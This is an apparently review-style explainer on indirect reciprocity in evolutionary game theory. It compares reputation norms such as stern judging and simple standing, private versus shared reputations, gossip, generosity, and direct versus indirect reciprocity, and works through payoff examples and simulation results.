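| Bad | Bad | Depends on the norm | Either | Either |

*Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2021) summarizes the shared features in four principles. Good people who help one another stay good. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person should refuse to help a bad one, and stays good after refusing. A bad person can regain a good reputation by helping a good person once.

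Carl can therefore repair his reputation by helping Ruth. He gives up 1 point, and the next donor will give him 3. If he could never repair his reputation, he would have no reason to help anyone again, and each accidental refusal would permanently exclude someone from cooperation.

Each of the three entries marked "either" can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight. The norms can differ on these entries because nearly everyone is good when mistakes are rare. Donors seldom meet a bad recipient, and two bad people meet even less often. Image scoring is not among the eight because it does not justify refusing a bad recipient.

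Some more permissive norms also work, but only if help is more valuable. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) describes a "secondary sixteen" that require b to be more than twice c, as it is in the running example. In the same analysis, donors can also harm a bad recipient, at a loss to themselves, instead of just refusing to help. If observers regard this as justified, the recipient's heavier loss can sustain cooperation at a lower ratio of benefit to cost, unless the donor loses too much by punishing.

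Ohtsuki and Iwasa's result assumes that reputations are public and that everyone agrees on them. Observers may make mistakes, but the whole community then shares them. Without this agreement, if Ruth refuses to help Carl because she thinks he is bad, and Daniel thinks Carl is good, Daniel will see her justified refusal as an offence.

Stern judging did much worse in the network simulations of *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, where players had a fixed set of contacts and no shared list of reputations. A stern judge used a few recent moves by people around her to infer whether a partner deserved help. When she had no moves to judge from, she cooperated with probability one half. Stern judging died out in every simulation, apparently because these random early moves led to repeated misinterpretations. The simulations tested a local version of the norm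 under unfavourable conditions, so they don't contradict the result for public reputations.

### Do people excuse justified refusals?

People reward generosity towards others. In Wedekind and Milinski's experiment with Swiss students, those who had given more generally received more. But this result fits both standing and image scoring, since someone who usually helps has a good reputation under either rule. To tell the two apart, researchers have to see whether people still help a donor who has refused a known defector.

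In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested whether people judge others by standing or by image scoring. They included in each group a player who always refused to give, and looked at how others treated those who refused this player in turn. Standing would excuse such refusals, but they tended to count against the refuser, as image scoring predicts. One likely reason is that judging a refusal by standing requires people to remember what the recipient had done before as well as the donor's decision.

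Information about the recipient still seems to matter when people can see it. In 2005 the economists Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels reported that cooperation rose when players saw a partner's last decision, at least when helping was expensive. It rose further when they also learned about the reputation of the person that decision had affected.

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (2020) suggests that people may be neutral about such refusals. That would differ from both image scoring, which counts the refusal as bad, and the leading eight, which count it as good when the donor is good.

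Reputation could still protect a donor who refuses a defector if people neither admire her for it nor hold it against her. If Ruth's reputation is good and refusing Carl leaves it unchanged, Daniel will help her and she will earn 3 points, just as under simple standing. Roberts simulated a version of standing in which refusing a defector did not change the donor's reputation. Even when donors could not choose their recipients, they cooperated 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent under image scoring.

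### Reputation in groups

In a group, people cannot withhold help from one member without hurting the others too. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied three-player public goods games. Each player decides whether to contribute 1 unit to a pot, which the game multiplies by a factor R and divides equally among the three. Observers judge each player by what she did, her reputation and how many of her co-players have good reputations.

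The norms that sustained the most cooperation followed a rule the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both co-players are good, and loses her good reputation if she doesn't. But if exactly one co-player is bad, a good player should contribute nothing, and she keeps her good reputation when she does this.

A lone free rider would profit if players stopped contributing only when both co-players were bad, though that rule might seem fairer. Suppose R is 2 and Carl always free rides in a group with Ruth and Daniel, who are both good. If they still contribute, the pot grows to 4 units and Carl gets 4/3, more than the 1 unit he would gain if all three contributed. His bad reputation would not lower his payoff in such a group. If they both stop, he gets 0. Ruth and Daniel also lose the gains they could have made together, but neither counts this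 against the other.

The rule leaves open what players should do when both co-players are bad. As with the leading eight, this situation is so rare in a cooperative population that it hardly affects which norms survive. It accounts for four of the twelve entries in the table of judgements, since the player may be good or bad and may contribute or not. When exactly one co-player is bad, three more entries are open: how to judge a good player who contributes, a bad player who contributes and a bad player who doesn't. The seven open entries give 2⁷ = 128 successful norms, each paired with one stable strategy. The researchers tested the stability of every combination of norm and strategy, with each kind of error occurring 2 per cent of the time.

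| Multiplier R | Stable combinations with some cooperation | Of these, combinations that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 656 | 128 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 128 |
| 1.1 | 128 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 | 24 |

In the table, only combinations that follow the rule were stable at R = 1.1, where cooperation is barely worthwhile. When contributions were more valuable, many other combinations were also stable, though they produced less cooperation. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than that of Wei and colleagues, who describe the rule as necessary and sufficient for cooperation. Games with four players gave similar results.

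A group that follows the rule may still fail to recover once most of its members have bad reputations. In a pair, a bad player can restore her reputation by helping one good person, but in a group of three she may need two good co-players, who are hard to find when nearly everyone is bad. For 12 of the 128 successful combinations, Wei and colleagues found a tipping point in the share of good players. A population that starts above it moves towards cooperation, while in one that starts below it, almost everyone ends up with a bad reputation and stops contributing.

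The tipping point appeared only under norms that make it difficult or impossible for bad players to regain a good reputation when good players are scarce. It also required observers to be much more likely to mistake good conduct for bad than bad conduct for good. Otherwise it disappeared, because players occasionally received an undeserved good reputation, which gave bad players someone to cooperate with.

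## When observers disagree about who deserves help

### How one misread act spreads

The leading eight sustain cooperation when the whole community shares one list of reputations. If each person keeps her own list, two people can apply the same norm to the same act and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose Carl helps a stranger whom everyone thinks well of, Ruth misreads this as a refusal, and nobody makes any further mistakes.

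| Event | Ruth's conclusion | Daniel's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Carl helps the stranger | Carl is bad | Carl is good |
| Ruth refuses to help Carl | Her refusal was justified | Ruth is bad |
| Daniel refuses to help Ruth | Daniel is bad | His refusal was justified |

Ruth and Daniel have both followed the norm throughout, yet each now thinks the other is bad. Anyone who still thinks well of Ruth will come to think Daniel is bad too.

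The disagreement spreads further under some norms than others. The next table shows how two observers judge a donor when they disagree about the recipient.

| Donor's decision | Observer who thinks the recipient good | Observer who thinks him bad, simple standing | Observer who thinks him bad, stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Good | Good |

Under simple standing, the observers agree about the donor again as soon as she helps, but under stern judging they disagree about her whatever she does.

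This eventually makes stern judges' opinions useless. Let a be the probability that two observers agree about a recipient, and e the probability that exactly one of them misreads the donor's act. They then agree about the donor with probability a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, so each round of judgements multiplies the difference between the probability of agreement and one half by 1 − 2e. If each observer misreads one act in 20, e is 0.095, and observers who start in full agreement agree 59 per cent of the time after eight rounds. In the long run they agree half the time. A stern judge then gives and receives help half the time, which earns her 1 point per round in the running example. A defector also looks good to half the population and earns 1.5.

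### The leading eight with private lists

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight norms in simulated populations of 50. Each onlooker had a 90 per cent chance of seeing an act and, if they saw it, a 5 per cent chance of misreading it. A player who helped lost 1 point, and the recipient gained 5. Players could follow the norm, always cooperate or always defect, and they tended to imitate those who earned more. The table shows how common each strategy was in the long run. Its second column gives one of the points on which the norms differ.

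| Norm | Can a bad donor become good by refusing a bad recipient? | Follow the norm | Always defect | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | No | 30.0% | 65.8% | 4.3% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | No | 89.1% | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| L3 (simple standing) | Yes | 0.5% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| L4 | Yes | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| L5 | Yes | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| L6 (stern judging) | Yes | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
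| L7 (staying) | No | 24.4% | 70.1% | 5.5% |
| L8 (judging) | No | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The four norms that almost vanished all let defectors improve their reputations by refusing to help one another. When a third of the population always defected, followers of these norms considered 31 to 50 per cent of the defectors good. L8 survived half the time only because its followers came to consider everyone bad, so they behaved exactly like defectors.

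Consistent standing was the only norm that competed successfully with the others, but it did not produce full cooperation. Even when everyone saw every act, a population consisting only of its followers cooperated less than 70 per cent of the time once the error rate exceeded 5 per cent. It could also become less common when competing with strategies that differed from it in a single judgement.

A group usually recovers from a single disagreement. Hilbe and colleagues calculated what happens if one player wrongly thinks another bad and nobody makes another mistake. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, everyone always ends up thinking well of everyone else. Under stern judging, a group of 50 recovers 98 per cent of the time. In the other 2 per cent, one player and the rest of the group end up thinking each other bad. But recovery under stern judging takes about 175 interactions on average, and at the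 error rate in the simulations, about two people misread every act, so new disagreements arrive much faster than the group can settle old ones.

### Norms that survive private judgement

Simple standing looks much better in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023), which compares all 16 norms that depend only on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. In its model, everyone in a large population sees every act but judges it separately. Simple standing could resist invasion by any of the other 15 norms, and cooperation was nearly full when errors were rare. Stern judging could not resist all the others at any error rate or value of help.

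Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested whether a norm that everybody already follows can keep out a few newcomers. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, a small population could drift to universal defection by chance, and simple standing then had less than one chance in a thousand of spreading from a single follower. Simple standing can therefore be stable once everybody follows it, yet very unlikely to become established among defectors.

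Simple standing also stops being stable when help is too valuable. Suppose everyone uses it and misjudges a small share ε of acts. About ε of the people Ruth meets look bad to her only because she has misjudged them. About another ε look bad to nearly everyone, because they recently misjudged someone and refused to help a person others thought good. So when Ruth meets someone she thinks bad, there is about an even chance that everyone else thinks him good. Refusing him saves her c, but half the time she loses the next donor's help, worth b. She therefore gains by refusing only if b < 2c.

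With b = 3 and c = 1, Ruth saves 1 point by refusing to help but loses 1.5 on average, so she does better by helping everybody. Unconditional cooperators can then spread, which makes it easier for defectors to spread after them.

In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), Fujimoto and Ohtsuki extended the analysis to the rest of the leading eight, testing them against unconditional cooperators and defectors. Under L1, L4 and L7, as under simple standing, a good donor who helps a bad recipient stays good, so observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor. These norms bring nearly full cooperation, but they too are stable only if b is between c and 2c when errors are rare.

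Under L2 and L5, a good donor who helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation. This spreads disagreements further, and cooperation settles at around 80 per cent even when errors are fairly rare. But unconditional cooperators also sometimes lose their good reputations, so these norms resist them over a wider range of benefits. That fits the success of consistent standing in the earlier simulations, where b was five times c. Under L6 and L8, anyone who helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation, and people cooperate at most half the time.

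All these results assume that people often witness the same acts. If only one onlooker sees each act, opinions become statistically independent, and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) proves that no cooperative norm is then evolutionarily stable. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to help Carl. She cares how Daniel will judge her, which depends on Daniel's opinion of Carl. If she can't infer his opinion from her own, she has no reason to act on hers. She should help everyone if reputation is valuable enough, and otherwise no one. The proof does not rule out a stable mixture of several strategies.

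### Institutions and gossip

One remedy is an institution that judges each act once and announces a verdict that everybody adopts. Even frequent mistakes then do surprisingly little damage to incentives. If the institution errs with probability ε, helping a good recipient raises the donor's chance of a good reputation from ε to 1 − ε. Under simple standing or stern judging, helping is worthwhile when

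(1 − 2ε)b > c.

In the running example, this holds as long as fewer than one verdict in three is wrong. Mistakes matter less when reputations are shared, because everyone makes the same ones. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* works out which norms are stable at any error rate in such communities, but its conditions do not carry over to private lists.

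Gossip can bring opinions together without an institution. Murase and Hilbe analyse a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues in which people first form their own opinions and then repeatedly copy one another's opinions of third parties. With b = 3, c = 1 and 2 per cent of judgements wrong, their formula implies that stern judging becomes stable once gossip removes about 18 per cent of the disagreement that independent opinions would produce. People then help 60 per cent of the time, and gossip has to remove just over half of the disagreement to raise that to 90 per cent. The analysis tests stability against rivals who differ in whom they help, but not against rivals who judge by a different rule.

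Gossip works less well when people gossip only within their own circles. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divides a population into gossip groups, each with its own shared opinions. As the number of groups grows, stern judging and shunning can stop keeping out defectors, whereas simple standing keeps them out however many groups there are. The example sets b = 2c and tests only defectors, so it does not rule out invasion by unconditional cooperators.

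People who rely on reports can also be lied to. In the simulations in *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, cooperation disappeared in almost all runs. It disappeared in every run under stern judging, but fared better under simple standing and shunning.

### Generosity in judging and in acting

Generosity repairs most of the harm that errors do to tit-for-tat, so it might also help when observers disagree. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) examines two kinds. A player who is generous in judging sometimes gives a good reputation to someone who counts as bad under the norm. A player who is generous in acting sometimes helps someone she still considers bad.

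The table shows the results for L1, using the payoffs and error rate from Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. In the first two rows, a third of the players followed L1, a third always cooperated and a third always defected, and generous players forgave 5 per cent of the time. The last row shows the long-run share of defectors when players could change strategy.

| | No generosity | Generous judging | Generous acting |
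|---|---|---|---|
| L1 players' bad opinions of one another | 11.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% |
| L1 players' good opinions of defectors | 7.5% | 13.9% | 7.4% |
| Long-run share of defectors | 65.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% |

Generous judging increases disagreement because each observer decides privately when to be generous. If Ruth decides to think well of a defector, she will help him and think badly of Daniel for refusing to, which creates a new disagreement about Daniel. Even without errors, generous judging led L1 players to think badly of one another 4.1 per cent of the time.

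Generous acting avoids this because everybody can see the help. It improved the long-run result only for L7, whose share rose from about 24 to 27 per cent, though defectors still dominated. The best rate of generosity was only about 8 per cent.

Schmid and colleagues explain the difference from tit-for-tat by arguing that a generous donor bears the cost of helping and also risks her reputation with people who think the recipient undeserving. This explanation fits consistent standing and stern judging, which condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient, but not L1, under which helping always earns a good reputation. Generosity more likely hurts L1 by giving defectors extra help, which makes them harder to displace.

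Besides forgiving at random, people can soften a norm by keeping finer scores instead of sorting everyone into good and bad. With finer scores, which Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) propose in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, one misread act need not overturn a reputation.

### Counting defections

To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer needs to know the recipient's reputation, which depends on the reputations of the recipient's earlier partners, and so on. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) studies a record that avoids this regress. Each player carries only a count of her own defections, which starts at zero and is visible to her partner. Every defection adds one, whoever the partner was, and cooperation adds one only by mistake. Two players cooperate if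 both counts are below a threshold K, and otherwise both defect. K has to be high enough to allow for the few mistakes that even a careful player will collect.

As with image scoring, a player who defects on a defector damages her own record. The threshold can sustain cooperation only if she is still willing to defect on defectors but not on cooperators. Let μ be the share of players below the threshold, and suppose that players live long and mistakes are rare.

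Take a player who is one defection short of the threshold and meets a partner who is already past it. If she cooperates, she loses c but keeps her good record until she next meets such a partner. Before then she can expect to meet μ/(1 − μ) good partners, each worth b − c to her. She is willing to defect only if

(b − c)μ/(1 − μ) < c, or μ < c/b.

Now take a newcomer who meets a good partner. Defecting saves her c but uses up one of the defections the threshold allows. Her good record will therefore end one bad partner sooner, which costs her the same μ/(1 − μ) good meetings. But she loses them only if she lives long enough to reach the threshold, and the probability of that is 1 − μ. Her expected loss is therefore (b − c)μ, and it deters her only if

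(b − c)μ > c, or μ > c/(b − c).

In the running example, newcomers are deterred only if more than half the players have good records, but refusing defectors is worthwhile only if fewer than a third do. Changing b and c would not help, because the first threshold, c/(b − c), is always greater than the second, c/b. More elaborate strategies do not solve the problem either. Clark and colleagues find that records of a player's own actions cannot support cooperation in the donation game if each player must strictly prefer to follow her strategy.

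The method works when the loss from cooperating alone is much larger than the gain from defecting on a cooperator. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is far more dangerous for one animal than for a group. Suppose cooperating with a defector lost 5 points instead of 1 and the other payoffs in the running example stayed the same. A player near the threshold would then refuse defectors as long as μ was below 5/7, so any share of good players between 50 and 71 per cent would satisfy both conditions. The loss must exceed 2 points for the two ranges to overlap. Even at 71 per cent, only about half of all meetings are between two players with good records.

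### When nobody knows anything about anyone

Cooperation is possible even if players cannot recognise one another and have no records. Michihiro Kandori analysed such communities in 1992, and Glenn Ellison did so in 1994. Each player cooperates until a partner defects on her, and then defects on everybody. Her partners do the same in turn, so defection spreads through the group until it reaches the person who started it.

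Suppose four people pair up at random in every round of the running example, and Ruth defects first. She gains 3 points at once. In the next round, there is a one-in-three chance that she meets her victim again and gets nothing. Otherwise she exploits one of the other two for 3 points while her victim defects on the other, and after that everyone defects. If W is what she can expect from the second round onwards, then

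W = (2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 0.9W,

which gives about 2.9 points. Discounted by a round and added to the first 3, this comes to 5.6, compared with 20 from cooperating.

The threat also has to be credible, so the victim must be willing to defect on people who have done nothing wrong. In this group she is willing, because she can expect 2.9 points from defecting at once. She can expect only 2.5 if she cooperates for one more round, since Ruth will spread the defection anyway.

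In a larger group, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first, so the infection takes longer to come back to Ruth. The table gives approximate totals if she keeps defecting.

| People in the group | Ruth's expected total from defecting |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 14.3 |
| 1,000 | 18.9 |
| 10,000 | 22.2 |

In a population of more than about 2,000 people, a player does better by defecting. More patient players could sustain the threat in larger groups, but Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky note in *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* that the threat fails whenever the population is large relative to the players' patience.

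The punishment falls on everyone, whether or not the first defection was deliberate. If one person in a group of 100 defects by mistake, about 15 people are defecting four rounds later, and nearly everyone is after nine. Most of them have never met the person who made the mistake. In a group of 1,000 where one move in a hundred goes wrong, about ten mistakes start spreading this way in the first round.

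Ellison showed that the players can limit this damage by using a random signal they all see as an occasional cue to start cooperating again. Cooperation can then survive a small amount of noise. The signal also helps in larger groups, where very patient victims might otherwise keep cooperating to slow the spread of defection. Because the signal shortens the punishment, they have less to gain from doing so.

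## Direct and indirect reciprocity compared in one model

People usually know both how a neighbour has treated them and how he has treated others. Models that let players use only one of these kinds of information differ in so many other ways that their results are hard to compare. In 2021 Laura Schmid, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Christian Hilbe and Martin Nowak introduced a model in which players can use either kind, or both. Pal and colleagues, who later extended the model, describe it as the first to allow an exact mathematical comparison of direct and indirect reciprocity.

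### A strategy as four probabilities

In each round of the model, two players drawn at random from a population of n play a donation game while everyone else watches. The two players always see each other's moves correctly, but each onlooker misreads a move with probability ε. Every player keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad, helps those she considers good and refuses the rest. Her strategy consists of four probabilities.

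| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| y | The chance that she considers someone good before she has any information |
| p | The chance that she considers someone good after a cooperative act |
| q | The chance that she considers someone good after a defection |
| λ | The chance that she takes account of an act she only watched |

A player with λ = 0 judges people only by what they have done to her, while one with λ = 1 judges them by their latest act, whoever it affected. Tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 0), and generous tit-for-tat is (1, 1, q, 0). The strategy (1, 1, 0, 1) is a simple form of image scoring, and (1, 1, q, 1) is its forgiving version, generous scoring. A player who uses generous scoring thinks well of strangers and of anyone who has just helped, and overlooks a share q of refusals.

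Players who use generous scoring don't consider whether a refusal was justified, so they need much less information than players who use one of the leading eight. They also avoid the leading eight's problem with private lists. If Ruth and Daniel disagree about Carl, this doesn't lead them to disagree about someone who helps him.

### How often pairs have to meet

Let δ be the chance that two players who have just met will meet again. Direct reciprocity can sustain full cooperation if δ is at least c/b, as before. For indirect reciprocity, suppose first that nobody forgives. If Ruth defects, she saves c, and her bad name lasts until her next game, when a new act replaces the old one. The chance that she will play again with anybody is

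r = (n − 1)δ/(1 + (n − 2)δ).

Her next partner is the person she has just refused with probability 1/(n − 1), and she then loses b for certain. Otherwise he is an onlooker. Cooperating raises her chance of his help from ε to 1 − ε, so defecting costs her (1 − 2ε)b on average. Cooperation is at least as good when

c ≤ r × (b + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)b)/(n − 1).

Substituting for r and rearranging gives

δ ≥ c/(b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)).

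With 50 players, b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the denominator is 3 + 48 × 1.4 = 70.2, so the threshold for indirect reciprocity is about 0.014, compared with 0.33 for direct reciprocity. At the direct threshold, each player can expect about 25 more games, or half a game with each of the 49 others. At the indirect threshold, she can expect 0.7 more games in total.

| Share of acts that onlookers misread | Threshold for indirect reciprocity |
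|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0.079 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 |
| 0.34 | 0.926 |

The advantage reverses once ε passes (1 − c/b)/2, which is one third in the example. At that point (1 − 2ε)b equals c, so Ruth loses exactly as much in onlookers' help as she saves by defecting. Reputation works easily when onlookers misread 30 per cent of acts, but at 35 per cent it cannot sustain full cooperation however often people meet. An institution that announces verdicts on everyone's behalf faces the same limit.

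This comparison assumes that people never misread what happens to them. If direct observation is as noisy as indirect observation, the thresholds become c/((1 − 2ε)b) for direct reciprocity and c/((n − 1)(1 − 2ε)b − (n − 2)c) for indirect reciprocity. At ε = 0.1 they are 0.42 and 0.014, and both reach 1 when ε is one third. Indirect reciprocity then works wherever direct reciprocity does. In this equilibrium analysis, direct reciprocity can have the lower threshold only because first-hand information is more accurate.

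### Generous scoring and mixed strategies

Under image scoring, Ruth benefits from helping even a known defector. Generous scoring removes this incentive because players forgive just enough refusals that she loses exactly as much from the damage to her reputation as she saves by refusing. No other strategy, however complex, would give her a higher payoff, so she has no reason to switch.

To find the right level of forgiveness, consider how much a defection has to lower someone's chance of being considered good. For a player who takes account of watched acts with probability λ, the required difference between p and q is

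p − q = [1 + (n − 2)δλ]/[1 + (n − 2)(1 − 2ε)λ] × c/(δb).

Setting p = 1 gives the level of forgiveness. The table shows it for 50 players at ε = 0.1.

| Chance of meeting again, δ | Generous tit-for-tat | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cannot sustain cooperation | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The formula also shows why mixing the two kinds of reciprocity never extends the range of cooperation. The required difference cannot exceed 1, since p and q are probabilities. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the fraction in square brackets falls steadily if δ is below 1 − 2ε and rises steadily if δ is above it. The requirement is therefore easiest to meet at λ = 0 or λ = 1, so if some mixture can sustain full cooperation, either generous tit-for-tat or generous scoring can too.

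However, generous scoring is a weak equilibrium. Ruth earns the same whatever she does, so unconditional cooperators earn as much as everyone else, and nothing stops them from spreading by chance.

### Which kind evolves

The researchers simulated populations of 50 to see which strategies would spread. Players tended to imitate those who earned more and occasionally tried a random strategy. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up. When all players had to use the same kind of reciprocity, indirect reciprocity produced more cooperation if pairs met only a few times, but direct reciprocity produced more if they kept meeting indefinitely, even when onlookers made no errors.

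The model's payoff formulas for very large populations show why. Suppose some players always defect and the rest cooperate conditionally, forgiving one defection in ten. The table applies the formulas to this case with b = 3, c = 1 and a near-zero error rate.

| Kind of reciprocity | Share of cooperators needed to out-earn defectors | Payoff per game of a lone defector among cooperators |
|---|---|---|
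| Direct, δ = 0.5 | 61% | 1.65 |
| Direct, δ = 0.9 | 12% | 0.57 |
| Direct, δ close to 1 | 6% | 0.30 |
| Indirect, any δ | 37% | 0.30 |

Under indirect reciprocity, a defector can't exploit each new partner once, because everyone has already heard about him. This matters most when pairs meet rarely. But cooperators who refuse to help defectors also look bad to other cooperators. If only one player in ten is a cooperator, the cooperators consider each other good only 20 per cent of the time. Under direct reciprocity, they judge each other only by how they have treated each other, so they always cooperate with one another. When pairs meet often, a few cooperators are enough to displace defectors.

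At δ = 0.9, direct reciprocity needs fewer cooperators to get started than indirect reciprocity does, but it leaves a lone defector better off. The researchers also started with populations of defectors and let players choose between λ = 0 and λ = 1.

| Chance of meeting again, δ | Onlookers' error rate | What players mostly learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | To defect |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | To cooperate using indirect reciprocity |
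| 0.999 | 0.01 | To cooperate using direct reciprocity |

The preference for indirect reciprocity depended on plentiful information and disappeared when onlookers saw only one in a hundred of other people's games. Frequent random changes of strategy also hurt indirect reciprocity more than direct reciprocity, because indirect reciprocity's cooperators do well only when they are common. The amount of cooperation also depended on how strongly players tended to imitate successful players. In the middle scenario, it rose from 53 to 77 per cent as this tendency strengthened, then fell to 62 per cent. The simulations are better evidence about which kind of reciprocity suits which conditions than about how much cooperation to expect.

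### Adding upstream reciprocity

Pal and colleagues add a fifth probability to the strategy, the chance that a player changes her opinion of everyone else after one person treats her well or badly. This lets players use upstream reciprocity.

Upstream reciprocity can sustain full cooperation under the same condition as direct reciprocity, δ > c/b, but it leaves little room for forgiveness. The highest level is

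q = 1 − (c + cδ(n − 2))/(bδ + cδ(n − 2)).

With 50 players and δ = 0.9, this is about 0.04, compared with 0.63 for direct reciprocity. A likely reason is that if Ruth refuses someone, he refuses the next person he meets, and the harm may pass through many people before it comes back to her. Even a little forgiveness along the way stops it from reaching her.

In simulations where everyone had to use upstream reciprocity, players mostly defected, both at δ = 0.5 and at δ = 0.99. In simulations where players could choose how much weight to give each kind of reciprocity, having upstream reciprocity available often led to defection, even in favourable conditions, if players mainly imitated one another. When they tried new strategies more often, they reached stable cooperation through direct reciprocity.

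### Several favours at once

Neighbours usually exchange more than one kind of favour. *A Unified Model of Direct and Indirect Reciprocity in Multichannel Games* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to pairs who play two donation games at the same time. Players rate one another as good for cooperating in both games, neutral for cooperating in one and bad for cooperating in neither.

Suppose that watering Ruth's garden is worth 3 to her and taking in her parcels is worth 1.2, that each costs her neighbour 1, and that she can do the same for him. If they treat the favours separately, direct reciprocity can sustain the first once δ reaches 0.33 and the second only once it reaches 0.83. If a defection in either game can cost a player help in both, the most tempting deviation is to stop doing both favours. That saves 2c and loses b₁ + b₂ in the next round, so full cooperation requires

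δ ≥ 2c/(b₁ + b₂),

or about 0.48. The valuable favour provides more incentive than it needs, and linking the games transfers some of the surplus to the other.

Linking two favours matters even more for reputation. If onlookers misread one act in ten (ε = 0.1), reputation alone cannot sustain a favour worth b = 1.2, because (1 − 2ε)b is 0.96, which is below 1. By Shi and colleagues' formula, a group of 50 players could sustain both favours together even if each pair had only a few per cent chance of meeting again. As in the original model, a mixture of direct and indirect reciprocity never works where both pure forms fail.

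### Friends and strangers

Mixing direct and indirect reciprocity does help in *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026). People in this model remember how a few neighbours behaved but know strangers only by a public reputation. They play tit-for-tat with neighbours and help strangers who have a good reputation. Reputations are determined by image scoring, which counts acts towards both neighbours and strangers.

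If people meet only strangers, unconditional cooperators can invade, which is the usual weakness of image scoring. If people meet neighbours often enough, unconditional cooperators can't invade, because tit-for-tat players sometimes refuse to help after a mistake and so give up less than someone who always helps. But if people meet neighbours too often, defectors can invade. A defector ends all cooperation in his neighbourhood, so nobody there gains from it and he does no worse than his neighbours. He is at a disadvantage only in games with strangers.

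For neighbourhoods of two, some balance between the two kinds of meeting keeps out both invaders if

b/c > 1/((1 − 2α)(1 − ε)),

where α is the chance that the community records the wrong reputation and ε is the chance that intended help fails. With both at 0.1, the benefit must be about 1.4 times the cost, so the running example qualifies. In larger neighbourhoods the range of suitable balances shrinks and can disappear.

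This is consistent with the 2021 result, which addresses a different question. In the 2021 model, mixing means using two sources of information about the same partner, and the question is whether any cooperative equilibrium exists. Kawakatsu and colleagues divide the meetings between neighbours and strangers. They ask whether one particular strategy would earn strictly more than two particular invaders, but do not test it against every alternative.

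In the model, a neighbour's conduct and his public reputation can conflict. Cooperation is highest when people help a neighbour if either is favourable. Overlooking a neighbour's bad conduct usually increases cooperation more than overlooking his bad reputation. But with neighbourhoods of two and both error rates at 0.2, the most forgiving strategies fail to keep out both invaders at any balance of meetings. Defectors then sometimes gain a good reputation by accident, and forgiving neighbours help them because of it.

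### One inference from both kinds of evidence

In all these models, a player applies a fixed rule to the latest act. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that uses everything it has seen to estimate what motivates another player. It values its own payoff in full and multiplies the other player's payoff by the probability that he is the same kind of agent. In the running example, it gives up 1 so that he gets 3 whenever that probability is above one third.

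Suppose Ruth is such an agent. She starts by assigning a probability of one half to her neighbour being one too, one quarter to his being selfish and one quarter to his being an unconditional altruist. One act in 40 goes wrong. If he refuses her at their first meeting, her estimate that he is like her falls to about 2 per cent and she stops helping. If he first helps and then refuses, her estimate returns to one half and she continues to help. The more he has helped before, the more readily she attributes a refusal to accident. Generous tit-for-tat, by contrast, is equally likely to forgive a defection whatever the partner did before it.

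Ruth can make the same calculation from acts she only watched. She interprets a refusal by considering what the person refusing had reason to believe about the recipient. This lets her recognise a justified refusal without a separate social norm.

The researchers tested the agent in simulated populations of ten, in games where the costs, benefits and number of options kept changing. It became the most common type when each pair met at least three times in private. It also succeeded when no pair met twice but players could often observe one another. The agent needed fewer meetings when players could see more of each other's games.

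When nobody met twice, the agent tolerated accidental acts at rates above 20 per cent, but selfish players took over once observers misread about 7.5 per cent of what they saw. The agent assumes that everyone present saw the same thing, so a misreading also leads it to misjudge what others believe. Its initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player in each simulation, so it might do worse against a type it had never considered.

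### Learners that value the future

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, ask whether agents that learn by trial and error rather than imitation need similar conditions. They mainly analyse Q-learning, working out which strategies are stable once two agents have learned them. The key quantity is the discount factor, which measures how patient an agent is.

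For direct reciprocity, grim trigger can be stable if the discount factor is above c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift can be stable if it is above c/(b − c). These thresholds are the same as for players who work out their best strategy in advance. Grim trigger becomes unstable when agents value the future highly and rarely explore, while win-stay, lose-shift remains stable. Tit-for-tat is never stable, because a patient partner learns to always cooperate with it and an impatient one learns to always defect.

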